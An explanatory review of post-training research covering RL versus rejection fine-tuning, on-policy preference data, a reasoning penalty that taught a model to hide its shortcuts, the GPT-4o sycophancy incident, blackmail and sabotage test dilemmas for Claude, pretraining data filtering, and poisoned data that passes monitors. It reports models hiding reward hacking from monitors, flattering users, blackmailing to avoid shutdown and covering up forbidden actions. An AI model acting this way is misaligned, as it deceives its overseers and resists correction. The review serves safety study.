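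Both methods trained Qwen3 4B on the same prompts with the same checker. One set had 100 easy problems and another had 100 of mixed difficulty. A third, "curated" set kept the 73 mixed-difficulty problems that the untrained model had solved at least once but not every time in eight attempts, which are the ones GRPO can learn from at the start. RFT sampled 192 answers per prompt from the untrained model in a single round and trained on the correct ones. GRPO sampled eight new answers for each of eight prompts at each of its 300 steps. Chaudhry tried nine settings for RFT on each prompt set and a single published recipe for GRPO, so better tuning could not explain a lead for GRPO.

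| Training prompts | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

The figures are percentages of 300 new problems solved, averaged over three runs. Chaudhry registered the curated comparison and its predictions before training, and added the other two comparisons after seeing test results. One prediction was that curation would recover most of GRPO's advantage, but RFT scored 2.7 points lower with the curated prompts than with the mixed ones. This is weak evidence that curation hurt, since running the same test on a different machine could change a score by 2.3 points, but it rules out a large benefit in this experiment.

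Curation had no measurable effect on GRPO either, because GRPO was already filtering out groups with identical rewards. On the mixed prompts, groups with eight identical rewards made up 26–29% of all groups early in training (the first 25 steps) and 61–70% by the final 25 steps. A list of informative prompts made before training would have been out of date long before the end.

The reward mattered too. With the mixed prompts and the same recipe, the model scored 63.7% when rewarded for stating any final answer and 47.7% when rewarded at random. The untrained model scored 67.3%.

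That last figure also shows a weakness in the comparison. RFT hardly improved on the untrained model, so GRPO's lead over RFT is about as large as its lead over no training. One likely cause is that RFT kept few answers to hard problems. Easy problems yield far more correct answers, and only 595 of the 7,961 answers in the mixed set came from hard ones. GRPO's gains were largest on hard problems, where accuracy rose from 29% to 58% with mixed prompts. Chaudhry suggests that capping the number of answers per problem, a simple data fix, might narrow the gap.

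Repeating RFT also helped. After three rounds on the curated prompts, each using new answers from the latest model, it reached 70.1% and recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30%. The other 70% could come from four differences that the experiment can't separate: GRPO learns from wrong answers, refreshes its samples 300 times instead of three, has a larger learning rate and uses more samples.

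The result is narrow because it comes from one artificial task, one 4-billion-parameter model and three runs per method. It doesn't contradict Xiong and colleagues, whose version of RFT drew new answers throughout training and used far more problems. Chaudhry also cites Lu and colleagues (2026), who found that SFT on data filtered by difficulty could beat GRPO on unfamiliar test data in models that handle images. The particular data fix that failed here has the developer sample once from the original model and filter the results.

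### Fresh answers and fixed answers

The same question arises for preference pairs. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) defines offline training as training in which the model being trained does not influence the data. In online training, the current policy generates the answers that people or judges compare.

*CroCo* (2026) changed the source of the answers and kept the rest of the DPO pipeline fixed. EuroLLM 9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on its own answers. When it trained on answers from a 3-billion-parameter Aya model, it gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing. The paper attributes this difference to the origin of the answers rather than their quality. In support of this, the Aya model improved in 11 of 14 settings when it trained on its own answers. But answers good enough to teach a small model may be too weak for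 one three times its size, so quality could explain part of the difference.

Theoretical results also support training on fresh answers. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that if all of a learner's pairs come from the starting model, the number it needs grows at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error. On-policy DPO with large enough batches avoids this requirement because each improved policy covers good answers better than the last. The paper describes the resulting advantage as exponential.

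These papers refine an older finding. In 2023 and 2024, several teams had DPO-trained models write new answers, collected new preferences and trained the models again. Xiong and colleagues say this worked much better than training on fixed data. Tajwar and colleagues argued in 2024 for training on a model's own answers even when they are not the best available. Fixed preference pairs can still work well, as Geng and colleagues showed with answers from two small Qwen models.

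The objective still matters when a model trains on its own fresh answers. Xiong and colleagues also ran iterative DPO, which trains on such answers. On Qwen, it reached 48.8%, compared with 52.3% for RFT and 56.3% for GRPO.

A model also cannot learn from good answers that it never writes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, makes this point about online preference methods, and Chaudhry's results suggest that it applies to GRPO too. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the untrained model solved 98% of them and the GRPO models about 96%. GRPO made the model reliably solve problems that it had previously solved only occasionally. If the model never produces a desired behaviour, a developer probably has to supply it, for example through SFT on written demonstrations.

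### Putting variety into the reward

Reinforcement learning can also make a model repetitive. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on 10,000 real user prompts. Its answers improved, but the number of distinct answers it gave to the same prompt fell from 5.28 to 2.08. The reward scores each answer separately, so a repeat of a good answer gets the same reward as the original.

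The Darling method multiplies an answer's quality score by the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it in meaning. If two of four jokes use the same pun, each of those two differs from two of the other three, so a quality score of 0.9 becomes 0.6. A classifier trained on human judgements identifies which answers mean the same thing.

The team compared this with DivPO, which addresses the same problem by changing the training data. In each DPO pair, DivPO uses the most unusual good answer as the preferred response and the least unusual bad answer as the rejected one.

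| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.9 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7 | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5 | 4.34 |
| Darling | 55.2 | 5.49 |

Darling's new reward gave better results on both measures. The comparison with DivPO doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because DivPO uses DPO and Darling uses a version of GRPO. The comparison with GRPO comes closer, though Darling also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Darling also outperformed GRPO on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

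### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Changing the reward can also make a problem harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes before answering. The model could avoid the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

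Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were roughly 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those with some mention fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a 61% fall and might have concluded that the penalty was working.

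The run was small and was not used in any released model. In a comparable run where the training signal did not depend on the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused them to stop. Google gives the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic.

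A data fix could have the same flaw. If a developer used RFT and discarded every answer whose reasoning mentioned a shortcut, answers that took the shortcut without mentioning it would remain in the training set. It is safer to correct the tasks or the checker so that the shortcut no longer earns a reward.

### When user votes entered the reward

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

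OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. According to OpenAI, the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and the votes probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

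An invented example shows how the weight matters. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from user votes gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the votes have a share $w$ of the total weight, the honest answer leads by

$$0.2\,(1-w) - 0.4\,w = 0.2 - 0.6\,w$$

The honest answer scores higher as long as the votes have less than a third of the weight. It leads by 0.08 when they have 20%, but the flattering answer leads by 0.04 when they have 40%. A developer could fix this by changing the objective to lower $w$, or by correcting the data for people's votes for flattery. Neither the votes nor the weight is the sole cause, since the flattering answer wins in this example only when the votes are biased and their weight is high.

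The real case is less clear-cut because the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have contributed to the problem. The company has not published an experiment that separates their effects. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

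The votes were about ChatGPT's own answers, so the data was fresh, but this didn't prevent the problem. OpenAI's checks before release didn't reveal it either. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes among its measures in such trials, so a model that had learned to win votes by flattery would also have done well in the trial.

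## How far does safety taught through data carry, and what can a filter not catch?

Safety tests can mislead in the same way as OpenAI's user trial. Training a model on examples that closely resemble a safety test will improve its score, but may not improve its behaviour in other situations.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied this using fictional dilemmas that the company's Claude 4 models had handled badly. In each, the model is an agent with a goal and finds an unethical way to pursue it. In one, it reads that a manager plans to shut it down and finds emails about his affair that it could use for blackmail. In the others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

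Most of Claude 4's safety training used chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in a situation this training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters, often from science fiction. In one dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

### Training on reasons as well as actions

The team first tried training on near-copies of the test. They had Claude generate similar dilemmas and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on these transcripts barely helped. Choosing transcripts with the reward model Anthropic used at the time helped even less, apparently because it also evaluated such situations poorly.

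They then kept the dilemmas but improved the answers. They generated the new answers with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant now explained why it would not cheat, whereas before it had often just ignored the opportunity.

In a third dataset, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice without using tools. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over the three kinds of dilemma.

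| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misaligned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 22 |
| Near-copies of the test, good behaviour | 30 million | 15 |
| Near-copies, good behaviour with better reasons | 30 million | about 3 |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1 |

The advice data worked as well as 28 times as many tokens of near-copies. But Claude had also revised each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that revision, training on advice left the rate at 19%. Kutasov and colleagues don't report revising the near-copies in the same way, so better answers may explain much of the advice data's advantage.

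The separate audits are better evidence against near-copies. In an automated assessment covering a wider range of misbehaviour, training on near-copies brought no improvement, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models also differ in other ways, however.

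A likely reason is that every near-copy pairs good behaviour with the same kind of plot, so the model can learn to behave well only in that kind of plot. The examples in the advice data cover many subjects but share the same reasoning. Training on near-copies also makes a low test score weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

Training on text without demonstrations also helped. The team trained a base model on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, then on ordinary chat data. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Documents taught the constitution's content better than the same material in question-and-answer form. However, models trained this way still gave different answers to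 "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", so they had not fully taken on the character the documents describe.

### Where the improvement stops

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), writing for another Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and highlight the ones that carried over best, while Lindsey describes what often happens. He also mentions real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

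Checking whether training has carried over is also becoming harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. An audit that relies on transcripts could therefore miss misaligned reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports this caution for synthetic documents, reporting that fine-tuning on them did not protect models from the emergent misalignment that follows reward hacking. In one test scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop its developer from installing a monitor.

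*Teaching Claude Why* compares datasets, mostly under the ordinary SFT loss, rather than comparing data with objectives. It mentions that reinforcement learning on the same prompts had similar effects when the rewards favoured good behaviour.

### Removing knowledge before the model learns it

A safety example has to affect how a model behaves in situations the example doesn't cover. Filtering the training data avoids this problem when the danger is in what the model knows, because a model that never learned a fact can't reveal it in any situation unless someone supplies it.

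In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering by removing documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon, then training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents. In one version, a small classifier then reviewed the flagged documents in part of the training data. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

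The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, which applies a new training objective to a finished model. Circuit breaking trains small added weights to preserve the model's internal activations on harmless text and push its activations on harmful text in an unrelated direction.

At first, filtering and circuit breaking were about equally good at suppressing dangerous knowledge, as measured by proxy questions, and neither did much damage to general ability. Circuit breaking was slightly better when the model could see all the answer options, and filtering was slightly better when it had to judge each answer separately.

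The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of later fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the model was fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, but the same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' dangerous knowledge.

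Filtered models could still use the missing information when a passage in the prompt or a search tool supplied it. Models with circuit breaking mostly could not use such a passage. Combining filtering with circuit breaking improved resistance to several attacks, but no model withstood being fine-tuned and then given the passage along with the question.

Even 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands, and that collecting good training text may be harder. They also tried adding documents with false information about the filtered topics, but this often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because the documents still made the models more familiar with the subject.

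The experiment shows that keeping knowledge out of a model helps, but it doesn't separate the effect of changing the data from the effect of changing the objective. The filter acted before the model had learned anything, while circuit breaking had to suppress what the model already knew. A fairer test would compare filtering with a change to the objective during pretraining.

### Filtering token by token

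In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep models from learning medicine, a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, while preserving their knowledge of biology and other subjects. Instead of dropping whole documents, they marked individual medical tokens, which can appear in a document about something else. GPT-2 had picked up some French from short phrases scattered through English pages, an early sign that such tokens might matter.

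They either masked or removed the marked tokens. Masking leaves the tokens in the text but drops their terms from the loss. Removal drops those terms too and replaces each token with a placeholder. The two methods are equivalent at the end of an answer but not in the middle of a document, where the model still reads the masked tokens when it predicts later ones and can learn something about them.

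Rathi and Radford retrained their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, on medical text and measured how many tokens each needed to catch up with an unfiltered model. They compared these models with one treated with RMU, which changes a finished model's objective to scramble its internal representation of a subject. Models trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model. Masking the loss on medical tokens raised this to 3 times, and removing those tokens from the text raised it to 13 times, so editing the text gave much more protection than editing the loss.

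Token removal was also far more effective than document filtering before any retraining. With token removal, the largest model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. With document filtering, the factor was about 30. Both factors grew with model size. Models trained with token removal scored near chance on two medical exams, but did only slightly worse in biology and no worse in unrelated subjects.

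A model that knows no medicine can still learn to recognise which questions to refuse. After refusal training, the model with removed tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Filtering depends heavily on the classifier's accuracy. When Rathi and Radford added random errors to its labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing everything that looks remotely medical and training a larger model, though this somewhat weakens the model's other abilities. Rathi and Radford also warn that much larger models might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

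Filtering knowledge out of the training data withholds it from everyone, including legitimate users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), from Anthropic, studies an alternative that confines that knowledge to separate parts of the model, which a developer can switch on or off.

### Why dispositions are harder to filter

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language and a willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, while a disposition needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from many sources. For example, a model can put together an insult from words it learned in harmless sentences.

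Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case, which they call subliminal learning. A student model trained on a teacher model's output can acquire the teacher's traits even if the output is unrelated to them. Clarke and colleagues built on this work in the experiment where a model learned to answer in German from data that contained no German. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the transfer required the teacher and student to start from the same model. This suggests that the data contain a pattern that only a closely related model will pick up and that a filter based on meaning would miss.

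The problem extends beyond harmless quirks. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) describes work by Conmy in which negative emotion, political censorship and a tendency to blackmail passed from one model to another. These traits could still pass even after the documents that plainly showed them had been filtered out.

An attacker can also search for data that a filter will miss. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model while passing a monitor similar to those that Anthropic uses. Claude succeeded after enough attempts. The test favoured the attacker, which could practise against the monitor, and Anthropic has other defences. Still, the result shows that data can pass a realistic monitor and misalign a model.

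### What the examples have in common

A model can learn a trait that is almost undetectable in any single example, because a filter usually scores examples one at a time, while training adds up their effects. Suppose examples from a biased source push a model towards some trait by 0.05 on average, and examples from a clean source by 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. In an equal mix, a filter that measured this push perfectly would still sort only about 51% of the examples correctly. But across 10,000 biased examples, the average push adds up to 500, while the random variation largely cancels, leaving a standard deviation of only 100.

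Knowledge of a particular fact is easier to filter out because a few documents state it openly, and each of them looks suspicious by itself. Similarly, cleaning preference labels can work on individual pairs because a wrong label is often apparent from the two answers.

Even openly bad examples differ widely in how much they contribute to emergent misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimated this contribution for individual examples. Training on one selection of 5% of the bad data led to misalignment rates of up to 60%, while another selection of the same size led to only 20%. A filter that removed most of the bad data could therefore leave the most influential examples.

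Clarke and colleagues' dilution result goes further, because the danger depends on examples outside the suspicious set. In one test, a small image classifier made a planted error on 9.8% of test images after training on poisoned data. Adding clean images raised this to 60.5%, with the same number of training steps. They also describe the effect with a regression model. The share of the trait that appears in the presence of the trigger (the feature that only the poisoned examples have) is

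$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues assume that $c$ is much larger, since the trigger is a small part of each example.

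With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives an $L$ of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%. Unrelated clean examples leave $L$ at 3%, however many the developer adds. The formula fits the general pattern, but it doesn't explain why one model learned the trait from a large enough poisoned set alone.

Mixing in clean data can also weaken a hidden trait. Clarke and colleagues cite a study of subliminal learning in which drawing a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly stopped the transfer. In their own experiments, the outcome depended on whether something in the prompt distinguished the poisoned examples from the clean ones. In the German experiment, removing the names from all the prompts eliminated the effect.

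A developer who checks a suspicious dataset by training a model on it can therefore get a false sense of safety if they later mix that dataset with others. The same could happen when a company trains one model on the outputs of several specialist models. If one specialist has an unwanted trait, its subject area could act as the trigger for that trait in the new model, and the other specialists would supply the clean examples.

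Some newer methods examine the dataset as a whole. GradDiff, from Rosser and colleagues, identified the hidden trait in a controlled test with poisoned and clean versions of the data. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) predicts what a dataset will teach, then gives that prediction to a classifier that decides which examples to remove. It compares the result with that of the same classifier without the prediction. To catch the dilution effect, such a method would have to examine the final mixture, including data that passed every other check.
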